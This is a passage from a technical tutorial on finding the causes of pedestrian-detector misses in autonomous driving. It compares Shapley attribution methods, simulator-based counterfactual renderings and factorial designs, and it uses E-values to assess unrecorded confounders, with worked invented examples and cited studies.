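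In the invented dataset, far pedestrians are more common at night, so the two definitions give different results. The table shows the calculation for a far pedestrian at night, assuming the forest has learned the four miss rates exactly.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 23.25% | 23.25% |
| v(night) | 34.5% | 25.75% |
| v(far) | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| v(night, far) | 45% | 45% |
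| **Credit for night** | **6.2 points** | **2.5 points** |
| **Credit for far** | **15.6 points** | **19.25 points** |

Both columns of credit add up to 21.75 points, the difference between 45% and the average of 23.25%. The interventional credit for night is 2.5 points rather than 5 because half the pedestrians in that average were recorded at night. For a far pedestrian by day, this credit is −2.5 points, so the difference between night and day is the adjusted gap of 5 points. The corresponding difference in conditional values is 13.75 points, halfway between the adjusted gap and the raw gap of 22.5, so conditional values retain half of the confounding in this example.

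They can even give credit to an attribute that the forest ignores. If darkness had no effect, and the miss rates were 5% for near and 40% for far pedestrians in any light, night would still receive 4.4 points for a far pedestrian at night. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with coefficients β₁ and β₂, where the two attributes x₁ and x₂ have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ:

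conditional credit for x₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) × (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If x₁ has no effect, β₁ is 0, but a credit of ρβ₂x₁/2 remains.

### Which version should an analyst use?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so we can find out what an input contributes by changing it and leaving the others alone. Rozenfeld agrees, and shows that with two attributes the conditional version is the average of two causal models, one in which night makes people stand farther away and one in which their distance makes it night.

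Interventional values also have a drawback, because they require predictions for combinations of attributes that never occur. When distance and pixel height are both inputs, the forest has to predict whether the detector misses an adult who is 5 metres away and 20 pixels tall. It has no training examples of such people, so its predictions are arbitrary.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. In their test with a model of loan defaults, changing the attributes with the highest interventional values reduced the predicted risk the most. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they spread credit across correlated genes when the fitted model used only some of them.

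A developer investigating misses is more like the second, since they use the forest only to learn about the detector. But spreading credit helps to list possible causes, not to decide between two of them. Interventional values don't decide between them either. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that their argument concerns the program's inputs and not the causal relations between attributes in the world. If a forest relies on pixel height, for example, distance may receive little interventional credit even though it is the reason people look small. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only if the attributes are independent, and that every such method makes assumptions.

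### Three detectors on nuScenes

Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, were the first to explain a detector's misses in this way, according to Kuznietsov and colleagues. They further trained three camera detectors (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet) on part of nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and tested them on 36,000 images from 300 other scenes. About 57% of the labelled objects were cars and 25% pedestrians, so the results are not specific to pedestrians.

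The researchers described each object with 22 attributes and first examined them one at a time. Box size made the largest difference. Recall was 0% for the smallest boxes and almost 90% for large ones. Detection began at an area of 200 to 400 pixels, which is a height of about 22 to 31 pixels for a pedestrian of typical proportions. Recall was also about 20 points higher for objects seen from the front or back than from the side.

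Before training the forests, they removed attributes that were largely redundant. They tried to predict each attribute from the other 21, and dropped those they could predict reliably unless dropping them reduced the forest's accuracy by more than 5%. One of the seven they dropped was the label for night, which the time of day already implied. Removing these attributes makes the credit for the remaining 15 easier to interpret, but the credit for time of day now includes any effect of darkness.

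The forests correctly predicted 81% to 85% of the outcomes. The forest for RetinaNet was right 82.6% of the time, but always predicting "detected" would have been right 69% of the time, because RetinaNet found 69% of the objects. The forest identified 73% of the objects that RetinaNet missed. The researchers split the forest's data by image rather than by scene, so the same parked car could appear in both the training and the test data. Accuracy on new scenes may therefore be lower.

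In the Shapley ranking for RetinaNet, occlusion and object category came first and rain came last. Box size had led when Ponn and colleagues looked at single attributes, but it did not lead here, probably because it shares credit with distance and category. In their example of a single pedestrian, the forest put the chance of detection at 60%, slightly below its average of 63%. The short distance raised the estimate, while the small box and the category "pedestrian" lowered it. But a person so close has a small box mainly because people are smaller than cars, so the credit for size is spread over distance, box size and category. They caution that the values are uncertain because the attributes remain correlated.

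### Six detectors and three rankings

Kuznietsov and colleagues applied the idea to pedestrians alone in a study released in 2024 and revised in 2025. They tested three camera and three lidar detectors on the nuScenes validation data, and counted a pedestrian as detected if the predicted position was within 2 metres of the true one. The camera detectors missed 43% to 48% of the pedestrians. Among the lidar detectors, TransFusion-L missed 15%, Megvii 28% and PointPillars 37%.

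The researchers ranked the attributes in three ways. The first used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that measures how consistently detection becomes more or less likely as an attribute increases, so it misses patterns that rise and then fall. The second used mutual information, which measures how much an attribute reveals about the outcome, whatever the shape of the pattern. The direction a pedestrian faced, for example, ranked much higher by mutual information than by Kendall's tau. The third ranking used a random forest and the average size of each attribute's conditional Shapley values.

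| Detectors | Highest by the single-attribute measures | Highest by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Three camera detectors | Distance, angular size, occlusion | Distance, angular size, occlusion |
| Megvii and TransFusion-L (lidar) | Posture, speed, occlusion | Posture, speed, occlusion, angular size |
| PointPillars (lidar) | Posture, speed, occlusion | Length of the pedestrian's box, distance, location |

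Posture here means whether the person was moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. The agreement between the three methods for camera detectors is reassuring, but the methods are not independent. Kendall's tau and mutual information measure one attribute at a time without adjusting for any others, and conditional Shapley values may retain some of the same confounding. If the distant pedestrians were also on busier streets, all three methods would rank distance too high.

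For PointPillars, posture, speed and occlusion had little influence in the forest. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that some influences change in combination with other attributes. A walking person's box is also longer than a standing person's, so some of posture's influence may be attributed to length. But exact conditional values would still attribute some influence to posture, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

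A ranking over all distances can also hide differences between near and far objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and trained a tree-based model to predict which of them would find each object. Both missed 37% of the pedestrians. The researchers calculated Shapley values separately within four distance zones to avoid comparing a pedestrian 45 metres away with a nearby truck that reflects hundreds of laser points. This prevents many impossible combinations of attributes, but each zone uses its own average as the baseline, so the values no longer show how much worse detection is in one zone than in another.

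### Thousands of frames, 150 scenes

Weather had little influence in most of the rankings by Kuznietsov and colleagues, but they give two reasons for caution. The heaviest rain in the recordings was 3.4 millimetres an hour, and heavy rain starts at about 6. The data's roughly 6,000 frames also come from only 150 scenes, and the recorded weather is constant within each scene, so 40 frames from one rainy scene are closer to one observation of rain than to 40.

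Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective number of records = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of records, m the number per scene, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two records from the same scene. The formula applies to attributes that are constant within a scene. In an invented example with 100 pedestrian records in each of 150 scenes and a correlation of 0.1, the 15,000 records are worth about 1,400 independent ones. With ten times as many records per scene, the number rises only to about 1,490, and it can never exceed 1,500. If 15 of the scenes are rainy, the records from those scenes are worth at most 150.

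Having few scenes can produce spurious influences as well as hide real ones. In the forest for PointPillars, the dew point had a moderate influence on misses, although it had hardly mattered in the other two rankings. The dew point may only have identified particular scenes, though a physical effect is hard to rule out. If a scene contained several people whom PointPillars missed, a tree could isolate that scene by its dew point and predict misses there.

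Ponn and colleagues also found that rain mattered little, but this adds less support than it seems because their recordings came from the same collection. A few dozen drives in heavy rain would help show how much rain matters, but more frames from the same drives would not.

This problem affects distance less because distance varies within a scene, but the same person still appears in many frames. In *Occlusion for Free*, 1,237 detections of visible pedestrians came from only 420 people. The study calculated its confidence intervals by repeatedly sampling people at random, with all their detections, instead of sampling single detections. For weather, an analyst would have to sample whole scenes. Cao and colleagues took a similar precaution when testing their model by never splitting a scene between training and test data.

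### Equally accurate models

Kuznietsov and colleagues say that their forests' rankings do not necessarily represent causal relationships because of the Rashomon effect. This is the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 term for the fact that many different models can predict the same data about equally well. One forest may split mainly on distance and another on angular size, with the same accuracy. The ranking then depends partly on which forest the analyst trained.

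*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on nuScenes for a different task, predicting what the car would do and identifying which road user it was reacting to. The study trained 100 tree-based models on the same data with different random seeds. The models performed within 2% of one another, but their Shapley rankings of the attributes disagreed significantly. An analyst of misses can run the same check by training many forests and reporting only the stable parts of the ranking. It also helps to add the Shapley values of distance and angular size for each pedestrian before averaging, because the total should vary less than how it is split between them.

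A stable ranking can still be wrong about causes. Suppose the crew in the day and night example had not recorded distance, so light was the only attribute. The Shapley values of all accurate forests would agree and would attribute the whole raw gap to darkness, although most of it comes from the difference in distances.

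## What happens when a simulator changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed?

In road recordings, darkness and distance may be correlated because of where and when the crew drove. In a simulator, the developer sets both and can show the detector the same street, with the same people in the same places, once by day and once at night. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), which tests a program that plans a car's driving, describes this as a controlled change to one input with all others held fixed. Nothing in the scene influences the developer's choice of light, so there is no back-door path to block.

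### Rendering each scene twice

The developer starts with a list of scenes and keeps everything in each one fixed except the light. The pedestrian's clothes and pose, the camera's position and the random seed all stay the same. The seed is the number from which a simulator generates random choices, such as where other cars drive. The developer renders each scene by day, changes the light, and renders it again, then runs the same detector on both images with the same confidence threshold.

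In this invented example, there are 1,000 scenes with one pedestrian in each.

| | Found at night | Missed at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by day | 820 | 110 | 930 |
| Missed by day | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 16% at night and 7% by day, a difference of 9 percentage points. The 870 scenes with the same outcome in both lights cancel out, so the difference comes entirely from the 130 that changed: (110 − 20)/1,000. If b and c are the two kinds of changed scene and n is the number of scenes, the standard error is

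√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(130 − 8.1) / 1,000 = 1.1 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 6.8 to 11.2 points. With different scenes by day and at night, the same miss rates would give an interval from 6.2 to 11.8, and matching the precision of the pairs would take about 1,640 scenes in each light. If darkness made no difference, the 130 scenes where the detector's result changed would split roughly 65 to 65, and a split of 110 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

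The pairs also show how often darkness caused the detector to miss a particular person. The detector missed 160 people at night but found 110 of them by day, so the probability of necessity is 69%. The two miss rates alone would only place it between 56% and 100%. The 20 people missed only by day are also worth examining, since headlights may have made them stand out against the dark background at night.

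These figures assume that only the light differs between the two renderings. Even with a fixed seed, small timing differences can put a pedestrian in a slightly different position. A developer can check for this by rendering the daytime scenes twice with no changes. If 12 scenes flip in each direction, the 9-point difference is still a fair estimate, but the 69% is not. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes an automatic check for 186 simulated traffic cases. The check compares two runs of the same case, which should look alike at the end of their shared history and show a localised difference afterwards.

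Researchers first developed such tests largely for image classifiers, which name the object in a picture but do not locate it. The 3DB framework of 2021 varied the pose and surroundings of rendered objects. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) varied one property at a time across 272,000 rendered images of 92 everyday objects in a simulated kitchen. Networks that correctly classified 81% to 87% of ordinary photographs did so for only 21% to 43% of the simulated images, partly because the images were artificial and partly because the variations were hard.

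To reduce the influence of the artificial look, Ruiz and colleagues scored only objects that a network recognised in an easy reference view, and measured how many it still recognised after the change. Applied to the invented pedestrians, their method would count only the 930 found by day, of whom the detector misses 110 (11.8%) at night. It would ignore the 20 found only at night, so it can only measure losses, even if a change helps as often as it hurts.

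### One attribute at a time or all combinations

A one-at-a-time design starts from a base scene and changes each attribute separately, while a factorial design renders every combination. The difference matters when attributes interact. In the earlier day and night example, the detector missed 5% of near pedestrians by day, 10% of near pedestrians at night and 40% of far pedestrians by day. A one-at-a-time test that started with near pedestrians by day would measure only these three rates. To predict the rate for far pedestrians at night, the developer could assume that night adds as many percentage points as it does for near pedestrians (45%), multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor (58%) or multiplies the miss rate by the same factor (80%). The developer can find out which prediction is right only by rendering far pedestrians at night, as a factorial design would.

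*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares a one-at-a-time design with a factorial design for testing four factors that may influence how far away a sensor detects an object. The one-at-a-time design takes 100 experiments, leaves wide confidence intervals and cannot identify interactions between factors. The factorial design runs each of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations six times, for a total of 96 experiments.

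Factorial designs also use runs more efficiently. If the 100 one-at-a-time runs split equally between the base scene and four changes, each effect would come from comparing 20 runs with 20 others. In the factorial design, each factor is at its high setting in 48 runs and its low setting in the other 48, so all 96 runs contribute to every estimate, and the standard errors are about 35% smaller. The design also keeps the factors uncorrelated, so a plain difference between averages is already an adjusted gap. But these averages give every combination equal weight, however rare it is on real roads.

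### A stop sign in 972 conditions

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran a factorial experiment in the CARLA simulator, with a stop sign as the target instead of a pedestrian. They varied cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height over three levels each, and occlusion over four, and tested every combination, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. In each one, a car approached the sign at 30 mph while five detectors processed its camera images. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

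Fog and the height of the sun were the most influential weather settings, and more fog lowered confidence at every degree of occlusion. The researchers then ran another 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more kinds of obstacle. For these, the researchers mostly present individual scenarios instead of estimating each interaction, but we can compare some of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
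|---|---|
| Clear weather, sign fully visible | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear weather, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 13.5 m |
| Same ambulance, rain at night | About 12.5 m |
| Same ambulance, rain and some cloud by day | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the late detection in daytime rain to the rain and the ambulance together. However, the ambulance alone delayed detection by at least 12 metres, and bad weather added no more than about 2.5 metres. Rain could still delay detection more without the ambulance, because if the ambulance hides too much of the sign until the car is close, weather can add little further delay. The 972 scenarios include wet and dry ones without the ambulance, and comparing those would isolate the effect of rain on a fully visible sign.

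The researchers also made two real drives towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by 7 metres. At 25 mph, it was still near zero at 19 metres and didn't pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. Late detections and sudden drops in confidence had also appeared in the simulator, so they are not limited to rendered images. The two drives don't confirm what caused them. That would require several drives at each speed towards the same sign, both with and without the person.

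### Adults, children and fog

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments on pedestrian detection in CARLA. They connected YOLOv5, a detector trained on ordinary photographs, to an automatic braking system.

| What varied | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Person, clothing, direction and location | 25 in total | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
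| Adult or child | Not given | Children consistently not detected confidently enough for braking; adults fairly reliable |
| Short or long distance, crossing from left or right | 15 per configuration and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance, including with adults |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 per type of pedestrian | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult; children unreliable |
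| Fog at 50% | 5 per type of pedestrian | Children consistently missed; adults sometimes detected late |

The distance experiment covered all eight combinations of two distances, two directions and two types of pedestrian, in 120 runs. It could have shown whether distance matters more for children than for adults, but the study does not report failure rates for the individual combinations.

The failures at short distance are surprising because a nearer adult is larger in the image. Bennaceur and colleagues suspect that a cluttered background caused them. They kept the location on the map fixed, so changing the distance could also put different objects behind the pedestrian, and 15 runs at the same spot cannot separate the effects of distance and background. Repeating the comparison at 15 different spots would be more informative.

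Another possible reason is that the researchers measured failure partly by whether the car braked in time. At short distance, the car has less time to stop, so it may hit a person even if the detector finds them as quickly as at long distance. Recording the first image in which the detector reported the person would help to distinguish late detection from too little time to stop. The same problem affects their test of a larger version of YOLOv5, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. The researchers attribute its delayed braking at short distance to the extra 1.6 milliseconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in that time, so something else was probably responsible.

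The fog experiment cannot show how fog affects the detection of children, because the detector already missed them in clear weather and could hardly do worse. For adults, five runs are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all five had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 48% to 100%. With 15 failures in 15 runs, it would start at 78%. Both intervals assume independent runs, but repeated runs with the same clothes at the same location may be nearly identical.

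The contrast between adults and children is clearer. The study labels the problem "PedestrianSizeTooSmall", but the experiment doesn't show that size is the cause, because adult and child models can also differ in clothing and proportions. To test size alone, a developer could shrink one adult model to a child's height. If the detector then missed it as often as it missed the child models, size would be enough to explain the failures.

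### Distance at constant pixel height

To change a pedestrian's distance without changing their pixel height, a developer can double the distance and the focal length together. CARLA has a setting for the camera's horizontal field of view but not for its focal length. *CosFly* (2026) gives the conversion:

focal length in pixels = image width / [2 × tan(field of view / 2)]

For an image 1,920 pixels wide, a field of view of 87.7 degrees gives a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 51.3 degrees gives 2,000. CARLA can't change the field of view of an existing camera, so the script has to delete the camera and create a new one. The table shows the pixel height of a 1.7-metre adult.

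| Distance | Focal length 1,000 pixels | Focal length 2,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 85 pixels | 170 pixels |
| 40 m | 42.5 pixels | 85 pixels |

Comparing the two cases with 85 pixels gives the direct effect of distance, and comparing the two distances with the same lens gives the total effect.

It is best to move the camera back and zoom in, so that the pedestrian stays in the same spot under the same street lamp. The background still changes. If another adult of the same height stands 20 metres behind the first, the second adult is 42.5 pixels tall in the original view and 57 in the new one. The background therefore looks larger, and less of it fits into the image.

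Moving the camera back also changes how much of the pedestrian an object in front hides. In the earlier example, a car bonnet 10 metres from the camera hid the lowest 60 centimetres of a person at 20 metres. With the camera 20 metres farther back, the same bonnet hides the lowest 87 centimetres. This extra occlusion is part of the direct effect of distance. A developer who wants to measure only the effects of haze and weaker headlights has to remove such obstacles from both renderings.

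Enlarging the pedestrian would also keep pixel height constant. With the original lens, a person 3.4 metres tall is 85 pixels high at 40 metres. But nobody is that tall, and the detector might miss the pedestrian because they look too large beside ordinary cars.

### Changing an object's surroundings

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured how much detectors depend on an object's surroundings. They cut objects out of COCO photographs, then resized them, moved them or put them in front of another background. An image-repair network filled the hole an object left. The table shows how the number of missed objects changed for five detectors at a fixed confidence threshold.

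| Edit | Average change in misses | Range over five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Object shrunk | +106% | +41% to +168% |
| Object rotated | +94% | +62% to +147% |
| Object moved within the picture | +16% | 0% to +41% |
| Object enlarged | −9% | −12% to −5% |
| Plain-colour background | +13% | −3% to +43% |
| Another natural scene (single-object pictures) | +162% | +90% to +227% |

Shrinking an object leaves its surroundings unchanged and adds no haze, so the 106% increase in misses shows that size matters apart from distance. Moving an object requires the same cutting, filling and pasting but raised misses by only 16%, so the editing itself probably explains little of the increase from shrinking. Some of that increase could still be due to the mismatch between a tiny object and the normal-sized things around it.

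When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the backgrounds of pictures that could contain several objects, misses rose by between 24% and 72%. These percentages are harder to compare with the others because they depend on how many objects the detectors missed beforehand. An increase in the miss rate from 2% to 6% adds four misses per 100 objects, as does one from 20% to 24%, but the first is a rise of 200% and the second a rise of 20%.

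They also scored how strongly each type of object is associated with each type of scene in a large photograph collection. Detectors did best with pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, and worse with both unusual and very typical pairs. The share of objects with any matching box, even one with almost no confidence, fell by 22.5% in the most unusual fifth of pairs, 3.6% in the middle fifth, and 9.9% in the most typical fifth. Where a box remained, its confidence hardly changed, so lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects.

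The researchers tried five ways of blending objects into new backgrounds, and the pattern persisted. They also sorted backgrounds by a deliberately meaningless score, based on the letters in the object and scene names. With that score, the pattern disappeared, but misses still rose by 40% to 126%. Replacing the background therefore causes misses whether or not the new scene suits the object.

In unedited photographs, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the most unusual fifth than in the middle fifth. This agrees with the results from the edited pictures, but the comparison does not adjust for other differences between the objects. Those in unusual places may also be smaller or more often occluded.

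The photographs contain 80 types of object, so the figures do not apply directly to pedestrians. But they are a good reason to be careful when a simulator moves someone from a pavement to the middle of a road, because the change in surroundings may affect the miss rate as well as the change in distance.

### Editing recorded street scenes

Editing real photographs avoids some of the artificial look of a simulator. In *LANCE* (2023), Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues used a language model to change one detail in a photograph's caption, and an image generator to change the picture to match. They discarded edits in which the change to the picture did not correspond to the change in the caption. They tested image classifiers.

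More recent systems edit street scenes. *SceneCrafter* (2025) changes the time of day and weather in recorded drives, and reports that a 3D object detector performed surprisingly well on the generated images. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) also changes the season. When it alters individual pedestrians, a vision-language model discards those who look unrealistic. This improves the images but could distort a miss rate, because the remaining pedestrians will be too easy to detect if the model rejects small or dark figures more often.

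*SparseWAM* (2026) uses 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes, including night, rain and an added pedestrian. The image generator's instruction for night is to turn on the street lights and keep all objects unchanged. According to the paper, such edits can fail silently, for example by altering other road users or the layout of the road.

If the generator silently erases a distant pedestrian while darkening the street, the label remains, and the test counts a miss for someone who is no longer in the image. Erasing 3 of every 100 pedestrians could add up to 3 percentage points to the miss rate at night. In the invented example with 1,000 pairs, a person could check for erased pedestrians by looking at just the 110 scenes in which the detector missed someone only at night.

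Other researchers add pedestrians to real images. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts rendered people and cars into recorded scenes and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow. An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. This high detection rate suits the benchmark, which tests whether driving systems react to an obstacle less than about two seconds ahead, but it leaves hardly any misses to explain. A study of misses would have to place people farther away or in worse light.

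Inserted people can also look artificial. In *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025), rendered pedestrians stand out clearly from the real street until a neural network adjusts their appearance. But *BodyBridge* (2026) found that programs that make simulated people look real sometimes also turn them from front to back. This error alone could change a miss rate, because in the real recordings studied by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the miss rate was about 3 points higher for people facing the camera than for people facing away.

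### What else changes at night?

Besides reducing the amount of light, night adds shadows from headlights and street lamps. The camera may also use a longer exposure, which blurs the image, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. These changes are all part of the total effect of night, so the developer has to set each one as it would be on a real road. For example, a script that lowers the sun also has to turn on the car's headlights, or it will test a car driving without lights.

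Even the position of the sun can be ambiguous. Vassilev and colleagues use a sun 10 degrees below the horizon to represent night in several scenarios, but describe the same setting as severe sun glare in another, although a real sun that low could not shine into the camera.

*AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial search-and-rescue images, has a low-light setting that combines a weaker signal, sensor noise and a blue tint. Recall falls to zero in this setting, but because all three components change at once, the result doesn't show which is responsible. The paper proposes removing them one by one while keeping average brightness the same. In the invented example, suppose that removing sensor noise lowered the miss rate at night from 16% to 10%. Noise would then account for 6 of the 9 percentage points that night adds to the miss rate. Adding the same noise to the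 daytime images might have a much smaller effect, because noise does more harm when contrast is already low.

Other simple changes also alter several things at once.

| Intended change | What may change with it | Additional rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Day to night | Lamps, shadows, exposure, noise | Night without noise or without headlights |
| Pedestrian farther away | Pixel height, background, obstacles in front | Camera farther back with a longer lens |
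| Child instead of adult | Clothing, proportions, share of the body hidden | The same adult model at a child's height |
| Parked car removed | Its shadow, the visible background | The car just beside the pedestrian |

*Occlusion for Free* measures occlusion by removing obstacles. The researchers rendered 573 CARLA images twice, once with the people and vehicles that hid pedestrians and once without them. Dividing each pedestrian's visible pixels in the first version by those in the second gave the exact visible share of 3,293 pedestrians. Running a detector on both versions would give a paired estimate of the effect of occlusion, and placing the obstacle beside the pedestrian in a third version would show whether its mere presence affects detection.

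A simulated condition may also be milder than the real one. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) tested a detector on Virtual KITTI 2, which contains the same rendered drives in different conditions. The detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.94 under an overcast sky, 0.93 at sunset, 0.90 in rain and 0.68 in fog. The fog clearly harmed detection. The small effect of rain could mean that the detector handles rain well, or that the rendered rain lacks the spray and wet lenses of a real downpour.

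### From simulated to real images

If two renderings differ only in light and the detector misses the pedestrian in only one of them, the difference in light caused the miss. That conclusion applies only to that detector and that rendered scene. The average effect over many scenes also depends on their mix of distances, as it does in standardisation. If night adds 3 percentage points to the miss rate for near pedestrians and 15 for far ones, the average increase over 1,000 rendered scenes, half with near pedestrians and half with far ones, is 9 points. On real roads where 80% of pedestrians are near, it would be 5.4 points.

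Changing the weights corrects the mix of distances but not the appearance of the images. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) offers indirect evidence that many artificial night images lack something that makes real nights difficult. The researchers used several image generators to turn daytime street scenes into night scenes, trained pedestrian detectors on the results and tested them on real night images. When training included no real night images, only one generator led to fewer misses than training on daytime images alone. The other generators' images should have helped too if they had reproduced what makes real nights difficult.

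The most direct check would be to photograph real pairs, such as a mannequin in the same place by day and at night. If real pairs changed outcome as often as the invented ones, about 120 would be enough to detect a 9-point effect four times out of five. The developer should compare the real difference between day and night with the simulated difference, rather than compare the miss rates themselves, since a detector may miss more simulated people in any light because they look artificial.

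Where real pairs are impractical, a developer can check the simulation against an adjusted gap from road recordings. The recordings may contain an unlabelled confounder, and the simulator may render darkness badly. These errors have different origins, so if the recordings give a gap of 5 points and the reweighted simulation gives 5.4, each estimate makes the other more credible. If the recordings give 15, the developer should look for an unlabelled difference between the day and night recordings, and for something missing from the simulated night.

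## Could the cause be an unrecorded attribute or a shortage of training examples?

Stratification, matching and regression can make pedestrians comparable only on recorded attributes. In the invented day and night example, the 5 points that remained after adjustment for distance may be due to darkness or to another, unlabelled difference between the recordings. Even if darkness is responsible, people may be hard to see at night, or the detector may have had too few night images to learn from.

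### Differences that nobody labelled

The table lists some possible sources of the 5 points.

| Property | Why it could differ at night | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | The crew did most of its night driving in winter, when more people wear dark coats | Confounding by season |
| Motion blur | The car drove faster on the arterial roads | Confounding by route |
| Motion blur | The camera used a longer exposure because it was dark | None, because this is part of the total effect of night |
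| Camera exposure | The crew changed the camera settings between the day and night drives for other reasons | Confounding by equipment |
| Labels | Annotators drew less accurate boxes around people in the dark | Measurement error |

Inaccurate labels can turn a detection into a miss. If the annotator's box is a fifth of its width too far to the left and the detector's is a fifth too far to the right, their IoU is only 0.43, although both boxes cover most of the person. Labelling errors can also hide misses. Suppose the annotators overlooked 50 unlit people at night and the detector missed them all too. The true miss rate at night would be 395 out of 1,050, or 37.6%, instead of 34.5%.

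The best response is to label the missing attribute, at least for a random sample of a few hundred pedestrians. If that is impossible, for instance because nobody noted the camera settings, an analyst can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the result.

### The E-value

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the E-value as the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded confounder would need, with both the attribute and the outcome, to account for the whole observed association. If RR is the ratio of the two miss rates after adjustment for the recorded attributes, and is greater than 1, then

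E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The standardised miss rates in the example were 25.75% at night and 20.75% by day, so RR is 1.24 and the E-value is 1.24 + √(1.24 × 0.24), or about 1.8.

The formula comes from a worst case. Take dark clothing as the confounder. Let a be the ratio by which it is more common at night than by day, and b the ratio by which it raises the miss rate, both among people at the same distance. Dark clothing can then inflate the ratio of miss rates by at most

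a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, each has to be 1.8 to give an inflation of 1.24. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger. With a = 1.5, for example, b would have to be about 2.4.

Most real confounders would need to be stronger than the E-value to explain the whole excess. Suppose 36% of people wear dark clothes at night and 20% by day, a ratio of 1.8. If dark clothes also raised the miss rate by a factor of 1.8, they would inflate the night ratio by a factor of (1 + 0.36 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.8) = 1.11, which is less than half of the excess. To produce the whole 1.24, dark clothes would have to multiply the miss rate by 3.2. The E-value is based on a worst case in which everybody wears dark clothes at night and 56% do by day.

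### How large is 1.8?

*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) gives no cut-offs for a large or small E-value and recommends comparing it with the associations of the recorded attributes. In the example, far pedestrians are 3.5 times as common at night as by day, and being far away multiplies the daytime miss rate by 8. An unrecorded attribute much weaker than distance could therefore explain the remaining gap, so an E-value of 1.8 is not very reassuring.

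A high E-value can also be misleading. Before adjustment, the ratio of miss rates was 34.5/12 = 2.9, which has an E-value of 5.2. Distance accounted for 17.5 points of the 22.5-point gap between those rates, but an analyst without distance labels might have considered an E-value of 5.2 safe.

VanderWeele and Mathur also want analysts to report the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. In the example, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.04 to 1.49, and the E-value for 1.04 is only 1.2, so a weak confounder would be enough to make the gap compatible with zero. In a survey they discuss, 33 of 87 medical papers gave the E-value only for the estimate.

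Because the E-value depends on ratios, equal gaps in percentage points can give very different E-values. Darkness adds 5 percentage points to the miss rate at both distances, but the E-value is 3.4 for near pedestrians (10% against 5%) and 1.5 for far ones (45% against 40%). If misses are common, odds ratios need to be converted before they go into the formula. The *Methodological Tutorial Series* takes the square root of the odds ratio for outcomes with a frequency of 15% or more. The logistic model without a product term gave an odds ratio of 1.44 for night, which converts to 1.2 and gives an E-value of 1.7, compared with 2.2 without the conversion.

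The E-value cannot be used to tell whether a strong enough confounder exists. It also accounts only for confounding, not for labelling errors or for selecting pedestrians by a collider. If several important attributes are unrecorded, their combined effect can be very large, and VanderWeele and Mathur write that even a large E-value would then provide little evidence of causation. With three or four such attributes, they consider the data unsuitable for the question.

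### Rare in training or hard to see

Suppose the analyst has ruled out confounding, and darkness does cause the extra misses. The analyst still doesn't know why this detector misses more people in the dark. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its average error on the training images. If only 1% of the people in those images hold an umbrella, for example, errors on them barely affect the average, and the network may never learn to detect them. But an umbrella also hides the head and shoulders, which makes the person harder to recognise however many examples there are.

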